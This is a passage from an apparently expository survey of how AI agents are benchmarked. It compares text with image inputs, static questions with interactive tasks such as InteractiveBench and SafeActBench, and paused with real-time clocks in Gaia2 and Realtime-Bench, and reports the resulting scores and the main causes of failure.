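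| MMLU questions in TokenSwap, by Hua and colleagues | Pictures in place of some words | 97.2% | 88.7% |
| GSM8K, tested by Sun and colleagues | The whole problem | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Questions on scientific papers, tested by Sun and colleagues | Pages of the paper | 51.9% | 77.3% |
| Questions on Wikipedia articles, tested by Sun and colleagues | A screenshot of the article | 97.5% | 71.7% |

The top two rows use the same source of questions and the same kind of image, but the loss is 1.4 points in one and 13.0 in the other. The text scores also differ, so the teams probably used different selections of questions or different model settings. A single figure such as 11.7 points therefore does not describe how well GPT-5.2 reads images in general.

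With scientific papers, the model did much better from images of the pages than from the extracted text. Sun and colleagues had removed the questions that depended on tables and figures, so the figures in the images don't explain the difference. They suggest that the images helped because models are trained on many such pages. To check this, they typeset the same text as plain artificial images, and scores were lower than with the real pages. With Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.2 did worse from screenshots than from text, although screenshots slightly helped one smaller model.

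These results matter for tests of agents because a departure board or an airline's website looks more like a real document than like black type on a white background. A test made of artificial images may overstate how hard it is to read a clean web page. It may also understate how hard it is to read a photograph with glare or a bad angle, which none of these tests included.

### Training that narrowed the gap

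If models can already solve a problem from text, training might teach them to solve it from an image. Sun and colleagues collected a model's own correct solutions to text problems and trained it to write the same solutions when it received the problems as images. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 30.7% to 92.7% on images of GSM8K problems, close to its text score. This training changed only the part of the model that processes language, which supports the researchers' view that the model could already read the problems well enough. But training only the part that processes images also raised the score, to 85.3%, so these results do not show exactly where the fault was.

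Lau and colleagues selected mathematics problems that a model solved as text but failed as images. They then trained the model on the images with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's image score on their main test rose from 70.9% to 82.4%, above its original text score of 75.5%. Much of this gain came from general practice in mathematics, since the same training with text instead of images raised the image score to 79.3%. Training with images had a larger advantage over training with text on MathVerse, a test of problems with real diagrams. Training with text raised the MathVerse score from 54.5% to 57.5%, while training with images raised it to 65.8%, even though the training images contained only typed text.

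The drop in score when pictures of things replace words was harder to remove. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on more than 100,000 examples in which pictures replaced some of the words, and the drop on their test shrank from 23.2 to 16.7 points. When they trained it on the same examples with the words left in place, the drop grew to 26.8 points. More training on text can therefore raise a model's text scores without making it equally good with images.

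For tasks with many steps, Wang and colleagues compared training a model's image part alone, its language part alone, and both together. Most of their puzzles benefited from training both, but the language part usually contributed more, especially when the model could see only part of the scene or had to discover what its actions did. One puzzle, which requires matching views at different magnifications, depended mainly on the image part. The language part also has to connect the current image with earlier ones, so a model can score low on a visual task even if it interprets each image correctly.

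### From single questions to agents

Models tend to lose more points when they have more images to interpret. In the test by Hua and colleagues, nine models lost an average of 13.5 points on questions with one image and around 20 on questions with more. With blank images, the loss stayed close to zero however many there were, so the number of images alone does not explain the increase.

Replacing text with images can lower accuracy slightly on single questions but greatly reduce success on long tasks, because an agent looks at a new image at every step and its errors compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time with text and 97% with images. Over 20 steps, if it never recovers from an error, it succeeds about 82% of the time with text and 54% with images. By the same calculation, a threefold difference in success, like the ones GPT-5 often showed in VisGym, requires only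 about 5% lower accuracy per step.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because an agent can often look again and correct itself, which a single question does not allow. But looking again also adds images to the history that the model has to process, and a test with one image per question cannot show whether a longer history hurts performance. In four of VisGym's tasks, models generally did best with about four turns of history and worse with the full history.

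The evidence on long tasks is also older than the evidence on single questions. GPT-4o, which had the largest loss in the household tasks, dates from 2024. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest models in VisGym's comparison of text and images, date from 2025. Their developers have since replaced all three. The comparisons that include models from 2026, such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, used single questions, so they show that some loss remains when text becomes an image but don't measure how much of that loss current agents can correct over a long task.

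## Experiments that turn an interactive task into a fixed question

Researchers can also keep the images and remove the interaction, so that a model answers a question about a situation instead of acting in it. If models do much better on the question than on the interactive task, scores on fixed questions overstate what agents can do. The comparison is fair only if both versions require the same work, and in most of these experiments the interactive version requires more.

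The most detailed comparison uses InteractiveWorld, a simulator that Wang and colleagues at Meta and Duke University released in October 2026. It simulates a person wearing smart glasses and an assistant that sees what the person sees but can affect the outcome only by giving advice.

### How an episode works

InteractiveBench, the benchmark built on this simulator, has six families of 20 tasks. In Guidance tasks, the assistant leads the person through a procedure step by step. In Planning tasks, it schedules work or chooses a route, often with limited time or equipment. Accessibility tasks involve a blind or low-vision person. Decision tasks require a choice based on what the assistant has seen. In Prevention tasks, the person is about to make a mistake. In Finding tasks, the person needs an object whose location the assistant must remember or discover.

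Each episode opens with scripted actions in which the person looks around, handles objects and usually asks for help. The following loop then repeats:

1. The assistant receives the newest images from the person's viewpoint, a selection of older ones, and anything the person has just said. It can speak, stay silent or declare the task finished.
2. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays the person and turns the advice into a command, such as grabbing a cup or opening a fridge.
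3. The simulator carries out one command, updates the scene and produces new images for the next turn.

When the assistant declares the task finished or the episode reaches its step limit, code checks each object's position and state. The task succeeds only if every required condition holds. Some tasks also require a certain order, such as clearing broken glass before putting a cup on the table. The scene doesn't change while the assistant thinks, so slow models are not penalized.

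The simulated person must not solve the task alone. In Decision tasks, for example, its instructions forbid it to count, read or calculate. When Wang and colleagues tested this, it completed no tasks without an assistant and every task with a perfect one, so a failure in the main experiment is unlikely to mean that the task was impossible.

### One task in both versions

In one Decision task, the person has to approve a milk order. The assistant sees five cartons labeled VAN, four labeled CHOC and two labeled ORIG, and then a sheet with prices of $3, $4 and $5. It has to work out the total, which is 5 × 3 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 5 = $41, and tell the person which of three invoices ($39, $41 or $45) to put on the approval desk. The task succeeds if the $41 invoice ends up there and the other two haven't moved.

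To make the static version, Wang and colleagues cut each recorded episode just before the assistant had to answer or decide. They paired the images up to that point with one short question, here asking for the total. The tested model answers once, and a second model compares its answer with the reference, $41. During the test, nobody moves an invoice and the tested model cannot ask to see the cartons again.

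The question depends on the item's family. The answer is an object's location in Finding items, the next useful instruction in Guidance and Accessibility items, and the whole plan in Planning items. Prevention items require deciding whether to stop the person and identifying what is wrong.

### Scores in the two versions

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on both versions. Each cell gives the percentage of static items answered correctly, then the percentage of interactive tasks completed.

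| Model | Guidance | Planning | Accessibility | Decision | Prevention | Finding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 / 20 | 65 / 25 | 65 / 30 | 70 / 85 | 75 / 50 | 50 / 40 | 61.7 / 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40 / 15 | 45 / 25 | 50 / 25 | 70 / 70 | 70 / 30 | 50 / 35 | 54.2 / 33.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 45 / 20 | 45 / 25 | 60 / 35 | 65 / 55 | 75 / 30 | 60 / 25 | 58.3 / 31.7 |
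| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45 / 20 | 50 / 25 | 60 / 30 | 70 / 70 | 75 / 15 | 50 / 25 | 58.3 / 30.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 / 10 | 50 / 15 | 50 / 45 | 75 / 65 | 70 / 25 | 55 / 20 | 57.5 / 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 / 0 | 30 / 20 | 25 / 30 | 60 / 50 | 45 / 35 | 40 / 35 | 39.2 / 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60 / 10 | 50 / 10 | 55 / 35 | 50 / 50 | 65 / 10 | 30 / 10 | 51.7 / 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35 / 5 | 50 / 5 | 55 / 20 | 60 / 40 | 65 / 30 | 40 / 20 | 50.8 / 20.0 |
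| Average | 43.8 / 12.5 | 48.1 / 18.8 | 52.5 / 31.3 | 65.0 / 60.6 | 67.5 / 28.1 | 46.9 / 26.3 | 54.0 / 29.6 |

The models averaged 54.0% on the static items and 29.6% on the interactive tasks. The gap was largest in Prevention, at 39 points, and smallest in Decision, at 4 points. The static score was higher in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and family, tied in three, and lower in two. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85% on the interactive Decision tasks and 70% on the static ones.

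That reversal is a difference of three tasks out of 20. Even if the outcome differed on only those three tasks, all three would differ in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The model's 40-point loss in Planning is eight tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Most single scores in the table are still rough, because the standard error of a score near 50% on 20 tasks is about 11 points.

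The models rank somewhat differently in the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two sets of averages. Fable 5.1 is first in both. Claude Opus 5 rises from fifth in the static version to second in the interactive one, where only four tasks out of 120 separate second place from fifth. The clearest change is between two lower-ranked models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini answered 15 more static items correctly but completed nine fewer interactive tasks. Wang and colleagues also report many tasks that a model passed only in the static version, and others that it passed only in the interactive one. A static score can therefore give a rough idea of which model is better, but it doesn't show which tasks that model will complete.

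### How much more the interactive version requires

Part of the gap between static and interactive scores comes from the conversion. In one Guidance task, the person has to prepare a table for visitors. The static question covers only the first step, which is to close the open staff locker. In the interactive version, the person must also put out a sign-in sheet, a pen and badges, and lock away a spare folder. Fable 5.1 gave the right instruction in 45% of static Guidance items. If a task needed only two independent instructions of that difficulty, the model would get both right about 20% of the time (0.45²). This matches its interactive score, so the extra work alone could explain the gap in this family.

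Static Prevention questions also reveal part of the answer. In the interactive version, the person does most things correctly, and the assistant has to stay quiet until something goes wrong and then speak in time. The static version stops at the right moment, and the model only has to decide whether to interrupt and name the mistake. Every Prevention task contains a mistake, so the correct decision appears to always be to interrupt.

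Planning is a better test of interaction because the static question requires the whole plan, but the average gap is still 29 points. Some of these tasks contain surprises that no initial plan could include. In one, the person cuts a loaf of bread and finds mold, so the assistant has to change the plan.

In Decision tasks, the two versions require nearly the same work, and the gap almost disappears. The interactive version may sometimes even be easier. A model that calculates $42 for the milk fails the static item, but in the simulator it might find that no invoice shows $42 and redo the calculation.

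A model judges the static answers, while code checks the interactive results, so a judge that is too lenient or too strict would change the measured gap. Wang and colleagues counted static items without enough evidence as failures, which lowers the static scores and makes the gap look smaller than it is. They also ran each model only once on each static item, so the results don't show how much the answers vary between attempts.

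### Why the interactive runs failed

Wang and colleagues reviewed the failed interactive runs and labeled the earliest mistake that led to each failure. Depending on the model, 70.4% to 85.7% of these mistakes were errors of perception or memory, such as misreading a label or losing track of an object that had moved. Perception errors alone made up 69.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first errors. For Kimi K3, one of four other models tested only interactively, memory errors were more common (39.2%) than perception errors (33.8%).

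These errors don't by themselves explain the gap, because the static questions also require the model to interpret images and remember earlier ones. But an interactive task gives the model more chances to make such errors, and one misread label can spoil every later instruction. Classifying each run by its first mistake also biases the count toward perception errors, since the assistant has to look before it can plan or speak. A run with a misread label and a poor plan counts only as a perception error.

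Wang and colleagues also stress communication. GLM 5.3 Flash and Fable 5.1 had nearly the same average over nine separately scored abilities, but Fable scored 79.6% on giving clear instructions and completed 41.7% of the tasks, while GLM scored 69.8% and completed 30.0%. However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on clear instructions and completed only 30.8% of the tasks, so the comparison between GLM and Fable is weak evidence that communication caused the difference in task completion.

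Wang and colleagues found that, within a family, the success rate fell by an estimated 43 percentage points from the shortest task to the longest (95% confidence interval 29 to 58 points). They measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution rather than in the model's attempt, because a failing model may repeat actions until it reaches the limit. Compounding errors would produce the drop in success, but so would the additional objects and stricter conditions that longer tasks tend to involve. The researchers call the result provisional because they had to reconstruct some outcomes from saved records.

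The assistant receives at most 32 images per turn, so it loses older ones as the episode goes on. If this forgetting causes many failures, written notes should help. Wang and colleagues let three models write notes after each turn and showed each model all its earlier notes on the next turn. Success rates on Prevention and Finding tasks rose by 5 to 15 percentage points for every model. Results on other tasks were mixed, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 30% to 15% in Accessibility. Over all 120 tasks, Fable 5.1 succeeded on two more with notes, GPT-5.6 Sol on one more and Gemini 3.1 Pro on seven more. A model can write down only what it has noticed, so notes don't correct a misread label.

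### Real people in place of the simulated person

A model playing the person might follow advice better or worse than a human would. To check this, Wang and colleagues had three people control the simulated body on 36 tasks, six from each family, with four assistants.

| Assistant | Success with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the person | Average success with three human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 42.6% |
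| Muse Spark 1.1 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 21.3% |

The largest difference is 6.5 points, or between two and three tasks. With Fable 5.1 as the assistant, Gemini and a human participant had the same outcome on 84.3% of tasks on average, compared with 85.2% for two human participants. At these success rates, unrelated outcomes would match only about half the time.

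Having a model play the person therefore does not fully explain the low interactive scores. But the participants used the simulator and played someone carrying out the assistant's instructions. Real users may ignore advice, misunderstand it or act on their own ideas, and a test with three people and 36 tasks is too small to show how often that would change the result.

### A comparison with the same question in both versions

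A better-controlled experiment would ask the same question in both versions and change only how the model gets its evidence. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran both a loose comparison and a controlled one in *From Evidence to Action*. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, tests agents that change records, send messages or issue refunds through software tools.

The loose comparison used 100 tasks that each required one action. In the static version, the agent received all the evidence and a proposed action, and judged whether the rules permitted it. In the interactive version, it had to look up the evidence, choose the details of the action and carry it out. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 95% on the static version and 52% on the interactive one. GLM-5.2, tested with two scaffolds, scored 97% and 99% on the static version and 28% and 33% on the interactive one.

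Strict scoring accounts for some of this. An agent that refunds the right charge still fails if it did not first look up every fact the refund depends on. In the benchmark's full set of single-action tasks, agents made this mistake in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted. Agents that finished the checks before acting nearly always succeeded. The static version supplied those facts, so it left out the step that caused the most failures.

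For the controlled comparison, Lin and colleagues gave the agent the proposed action in both versions and asked whether to allow it, block it or wait for more evidence. In the interactive version, the agent still had to find the evidence itself. Each answer was correct in a third of the 99 cases, so an agent that always allowed the action would score 33%.

The gaps were much smaller. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in its developer's own scaffold, scored 5.1 points higher on the static version. GLM-5.2's gap shrank from 66 points to 13.1 in one scaffold. In the other, it went from scoring 69 points higher on the static version to scoring 10 points higher on the interactive one, but 23 of its static answers were in an invalid format, compared with one of its interactive answers. Having to find the evidence therefore lowered most of these agents' scores, but by much less than the first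 comparison suggests. Most of the original gap must come from having to construct and carry out the action, and from the stricter scoring.

Scoring can also make the fixed version look harder. In *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, the best success rate was 76% on interactive tasks and 31% on fixed ones. The fixed version accepts only actions on a prepared map of valid steps, while an agent in the interactive version can see the results of its actions. The two versions also use different tasks and apps, so the two rates are not a paired comparison.

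### Finding the evidence

Having to find evidence can lower accuracy much more when the agent must also decide what to look for. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tests this in medical diagnosis by giving a model either a complete patient record or up to 20 turns to question a simulated patient. Accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower with questioning. The models asked mostly relevant questions, but they collected only 10% to 37% of the information the researchers were tracking and often stopped early. Asking more did not reliably help. Kimi-K2.5 had the best accuracy, 42%, after collecting only 14% of the information, while HuatuoGPT collected 37% and reached 36%.

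Experiments on spatial reasoning produced similar results. In *Theory of Space* (2026), models answered questions about a set of rooms either after exploring the rooms themselves or after reading a scripted explorer's observations. They generally did better with the scripted explorer's observations, and for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the advantage grew with the number of rooms.

*Seeking in Space* (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. When the researchers supplied views along a well-chosen route, the best commercial models matched the human reference score. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra scored highest when the test supplied the views, but a Claude Opus model scored highest when the models had to collect their own. Perception seems to have mattered more in InteractiveBench, perhaps because the scripted opening often gives the assistant the information it needs.

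Interaction does not always reduce scores by much. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) turned 750 questions into conversations that revealed the same information bit by bit. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average for models that could search documents, compared with 39% in an earlier experiment on models without search. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models had to request the facts missing from arithmetic problems. Asking over several turns lowered accuracy slightly on simple problems and more on complex ones for some models, while GPT-5-mini's accuracy stayed about the same.

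### Deciding when to speak

The static Prevention items in InteractiveBench remove the decision of when to speak, and the gap was largest there. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this decision directly in *InteractionBench*, a separate benchmark with a similar name. Their instructions include "tell me when the water boils." In the offline version, a system has the whole video and states when it would respond and what it would say. In the online version, it sees the video only up to the current moment and must either speak or stay silent.

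Across eight systems tested on identical items, offline and online scores correlated at 0.18 for answer content, 0.06 for timing and −0.08 for staying silent when there was nothing to report. Eight systems are too few for precise estimates, but there is no sign here that offline scores predict online ones. Among six open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-4B was the most accurate offline but ranked fifth in the overall online score.

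Models usually failed online by talking too much. With one question per second of video, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77.8 out of 100 for timing but only 10.9 for staying silent when it should. In one task, it had four green traffic lights to report and spoke 104 times. The main experiment paused the video while the model answered, so these scores measure when a system speaks but not how quickly it can answer.

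## Experiments in which time passes while the model thinks

The simulator behind InteractiveBench freezes the scene while the assistant thinks, and most other agent tests also wait for the model. They show the agent the current state, wait for it to choose an action, carry out the action, calculate the next state and repeat. Waiting makes a test easier to repeat, because the result doesn't depend on how busy the model's servers are. It also lets researchers measure perception and planning separately from speed. Froger and colleagues count WebArena and Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, among the tests that wait.

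*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* describes an environment that moves on after a fixed interval instead of waiting for the agent. If the agent has chosen an action by then, the environment applies it. Otherwise it applies a null action, and the next state is T(s, null). An agent can fail by thinking too long, even if it would have chosen the right action, or by acting on an outdated observation. If the interval is so long that the agent always finishes in time, the result is the same as if the environment had waited. The effect of the time limit therefore depends on how fast the agent is compared with its environment.

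### A simulated phone with a running clock

Agents Research Environments (ARE) is Meta's software for building tests with a running clock, and Froger and colleagues used it to build Gaia2. The agent works on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a taxi service. It acts through 101 tools, such as one that sends an email. Gaia2 has ten versions of the phone, each belonging to a different fictional person and holding 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of messages, contacts and other data.

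ARE treats everything that happens as an event, whether the agent, the user or the environment causes it. Test designers can schedule an event for a fixed time or relative to another event, such as a friend's reply one minute after the agent's message. Some events produce a notification, which the scaffold adds to the model's input before its next step. By default, the agent gets notifications about new emails and messages but not about new products in the shopping app, so it has to check for those itself.

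The simulation's clock counts the time the model spends generating text. An agent with nothing to do can call a waiting tool, which makes the simulation jump from one event to the next, so simulated hours pass in minutes. Server outages would distort the timing, so Froger and colleagues pause the clock during each response, then move it forward by the time the response should have taken.

The scheduling seems accurate. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for training and testing agents, reproduced 50 Gaia2 scenarios and compared its scheduler with the original. Both delivered every event in the same order and within two seconds of its scheduled time.

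In one scenario, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother. The agent sends her a request in the chat app and tells the user. The user then asks it to forward the password to the user's father as soon as it arrives, so the agent starts looking for a reply in the chat app. Meanwhile, the mother answers by email. The model receives the notification at its next step. A successful agent then stops searching the chats, opens the email and forwards the password to the father. A verifier then compares every change the agent made with a reference solution.

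### Gaia2 scores by capability

Gaia2 has 160 scenarios for each of five capabilities. Execution tasks require many changes in the right order, and Search tasks require combining facts from several apps. In Ambiguity tasks, the agent has to notice that a request is unclear or impossible. In Adaptability tasks, plans change, such as when a friend wants to view a different apartment. Time tasks require actions at particular moments.

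Another 320 scenarios are altered versions of existing ones. The Noise versions add random tool failures and irrelevant events, and the Agent2Agent versions replace some apps with other agents that the main agent has to instruct. The table gives the percentage of scenarios completed, with GPT-5's reasoning effort in brackets.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
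|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
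| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 |

GPT-5 (high) scored 29 points lower on Adaptability than on Execution. Adaptability tasks require a change of plan, but they also differ from Execution tasks in other ways, so the change may not explain the whole difference. Slow thinking is unlikely to explain much of it, because the change comes only after the agent has finished the original request and reported to the user.

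The evidence on noise is better controlled, because Froger and colleagues varied the amount of noise in the same set of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 31.2% of the scenarios without noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest. The small rise at the low level may be due to chance, since there were 160 scenarios. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of tool failures and irrelevant events.

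Time tasks show the effect of counting thinking time most clearly. In one, the agent asks the user's colleagues who is ordering the taxi, and orders one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. It may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. GPT-5 (high) completed none of the time tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 8.1%. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting thinking time, GPT-5 completed 34.4% and overtook Claude Sonnet 4, which completed 26.7%.

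More reasoning helped GPT-5 on Execution tasks but hurt it on Time tasks. As its reasoning effort increased from minimal to low to high, its Execution score rose from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, while its Time score fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0.0%. In an April 2026 talk, Froger and colleagues concluded that models can reason well enough for the Time tasks but are too slow. For GPT-5 (high), this is true of about a third of those tasks, since it still failed the other two thirds when thinking took no time.

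The scaffold might also have slowed the agents, because it allowed only one tool call per step. Froger and colleagues tried a version that allowed several at once. With it, GPT-5 (low) was 207 seconds faster on Time tasks on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 8.1% to 9.5%. The one-call limit therefore explains little of the failure, at least for these models.

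Gaia2 is dynamic but text-based. Human annotators can see the phone's apps on a screen, while the agent reads text returned by its tools. GPT-5 (high) leads Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* with 42.1%, but the newest entry dates from September 30, 2025, so the leaderboard does not show how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

Researchers continue to use the benchmark for other purposes. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, used it to test a method for coordinating several agents. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) used some of the 800 public scenarios for training and kept others for testing. Future models may score higher partly because they were trained on the public scenarios.

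### Counting tokens instead of seconds

A test that runs in real time can give different results on faster hardware. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, avoided this by measuring time in tokens. In their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, released in November 2025, a game advances one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens. The slowest setting is 32,000 tokens per step and the fastest is 4,000.

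The gym has three games, which the model receives as written descriptions. In Freeway, the player crosses a road with moving cars. In Snake, food disappears after a while, and the snake dies if it hits a wall, an obstacle or itself. In Overcooked, the player cooks with a scripted partner that doesn't wait. If the model doesn't choose a move in time, the player continues in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and stands still in Overcooked.

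Wen and colleagues compared a reactive agent with a planning agent. The reactive agent, based on the model DeepSeek V3, must choose a move within each step. The planning agent, based on DeepSeek R1, reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out several planned moves. Scores range from 0 to 1.

The planning agent's average score over the three games fell from 0.92 at 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 at 4,000. In one game of Snake, it was still planning from the snake's position at step 1 while the snake kept moving, so its plan no longer fit the board. The reactive agent kept up at every speed but couldn't plan far enough ahead, and its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones.

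As a remedy, Wen and colleagues propose AgileThinker, which runs two models at once. One reasons about a long-term plan without interruption. Near the end of each step, the other reads the current state of the game and what the planner has written so far, then chooses a move. An incomplete plan can still be useful. In the same game of Snake, the planner's unfinished reasoning showed that the nearest food was a trap, so AgileThinker went for safer food.

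AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as time pressure rose, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder. Part of this advantage may come from extra computation, since two models running side by side can generate more tokens than one in the same simulated time. The method also needs tuning. The fast model did best with about 5,000 tokens per step in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, and it scored poorly with only 500.

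To check whether tokens are a good substitute for time, Wen and colleagues timed DeepSeek's public service. The number of tokens predicted the running time almost perfectly, at about 0.047 seconds per token. They then repeated the games with a real clock, moving one step every six minutes:

| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Reactive agent | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
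| Planning agent | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

A person would find six minutes per move extremely slow. Even at the fastest setting, 4,000 tokens took more than three minutes. The experiments therefore show that long reasoning can make an agent act too late even in a slow game, but they do not show how agents perform at normal speed.

### Three clocks for the same tasks

Tang and colleagues' Realtime-Bench runs much faster and uses images. It has 30 tasks on imitation websites and 20 in games. In one web task, the agent has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In one game, it has to steer a snake to five apples. The agent can receive a new screenshot with set-of-marks labels every second.

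Tang and colleagues ran these tasks with three clocks. Under the paused clock, thinking takes no simulated time, and the environment moves forward one second after each action. Under the wall clock, the environment moves forward by the time the model actually takes to respond, including delays on the server. Under the token clock, every token costs the same amount of simulated time:

delay = n / (B f)

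Here n is the number of tokens, including reasoning, that the model generates between receiving a screenshot and acting. B is the number of tokens that fit between two screenshots, and f is the number of screenshots per simulated second. The main experiments used B = 64 and f = 1, or 64 tokens per second. A model that generates 1,280 tokens therefore acts 20 seconds after the screenshot it was responding to. It misses the screenshots in between and continues from the newest one. In the rebooking example, the last seat could sell out during those 20 seconds.

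Claude Opus 5, at high reasoning effort, completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused, 30% under the token clock and 14% in real time. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 24%. Tang and colleagues tested six models under all three clocks. At low effort, the success rates in percent were:

| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62 | 44 | 18 |
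| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60 | 54 | 28 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 24 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 34 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16 | 22 | 16 |

Each task is worth two percentage points, so small differences may be due to chance. Over three real-time runs, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 6%, 16% and 18%. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each scored more than 40 points lower with the wall clock than with the paused clock, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

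One reason for these drops is that a paused clock lets the agent act more often. In a task lasting five simulated minutes, it can take up to 300 actions. In real time, Claude Opus 5 at high effort needed 5.2 seconds per decision on average, so it had time for fewer than 60.

More reasoning raised all six models' scores when the clock was paused, but had mixed effects when time was passing. Under the token clock, higher reasoning effort lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to 30% and raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. In real time, higher effort lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average over three runs from 18.0% to 10.7%.

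All 12 models took the test in real time. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average success rate of 42.7% at high effort, and it succeeded in all three attempts on 36% of the tasks. It was far from the fastest, at 4.0 seconds per decision. Jev 1.13, which chooses from a list of possible actions instead of writing text, took only 0.47 seconds but averaged 12%. Jev didn't play the games because it can't process screenshots, and judging by its percentages, Tang and colleagues seem to have counted those tasks as failures. If so, it succeeded on about 20% of the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

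### What went wrong in real time

Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review the failed real-time runs and choose one main cause for each. It attributed 41.0% of the 2,326 failures it could classify to handling time badly: in 19.0%, the tested model thought for too long; in 13.0%, it acted when it should have waited, or waited when it should have acted; and in 9.0%, it missed a change in its surroundings. Another 20.6% were unfinished runs with no more specific cause, and 15.8% were errors in operating the screen, such as clicking the wrong place. These shares are approximate because they depend on the judgment of one model, which was also among those tested.

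Some of these errors had little to do with the models' response speed. In one web task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to close bookings for two cancelled cruises. It closed both, but an update at 100 seconds reopened one. The model received the new screen six seconds later, waited ten seconds and moved on without closing it again. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road with a clear way around it, but chose to wait one second and crashed.

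### People and agents on the same tasks

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people and had five of them attempt each task. People completed 72.0% of their attempts at the games, while the best agent completed 31.7%. On the web tasks, people completed 7.3%, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 52.2%. Over all 50 tasks, this works out to about 33% for people and 43% for GPT-6 Astra.

In the games, people had the advantage of speed, acting every 0.87 seconds on average while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules on the web tasks. Participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, but they didn't see the website until the clock was running.

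A score of 7.3% means about 11 of 150 attempts succeeded. This result doesn't show that agents would outperform an experienced travel clerk, who would already know the booking system and its rules. The time limits may also be unrealistic, since a deadline that nearly everyone misses would be unusual on a real website.

### Choosing a clock

Pausing the clock tests whether an agent can choose suitable actions when it has unlimited time to think. This is the right test for tasks in which nothing changes while the agent thinks, such as most programming or filling in a form. It also helps explain why an agent failed, because if the agent fails even with the clock paused, speed can't be the only problem.

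A wall clock measures the whole service a user would receive, including the model, its hardware and the connection to it. This is the relevant measure for a traveler trying to buy the last seat, because the seat is gone whatever caused the delay. But the result may change when the company adds servers or many people are using the model. The route to the model can also affect the result. Tang and colleagues reached GPT-6 Astra through OpenRouter, an intermediary that gives access to many companies' models, and Claude Opus 5 directly through Anthropic.

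A token clock removes these differences and measures how few tokens a model needs to reason. Another team can repeat the test on different hardware and count the same output as the same amount of time. However, the clock also removes speed differences that come from the models themselves. A small model generates each token faster than a large one on the same hardware, and developers may have chosen it for that speed.

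This matters for GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which their developers designed for quick responses. At high effort, they placed third and joint fourth of the six models in real time, but fifth and sixth under the token clock. Tang and colleagues suggest that fast serving explains some of their real-time success. That is reasonable, but users of these models also benefit from the fast responses.

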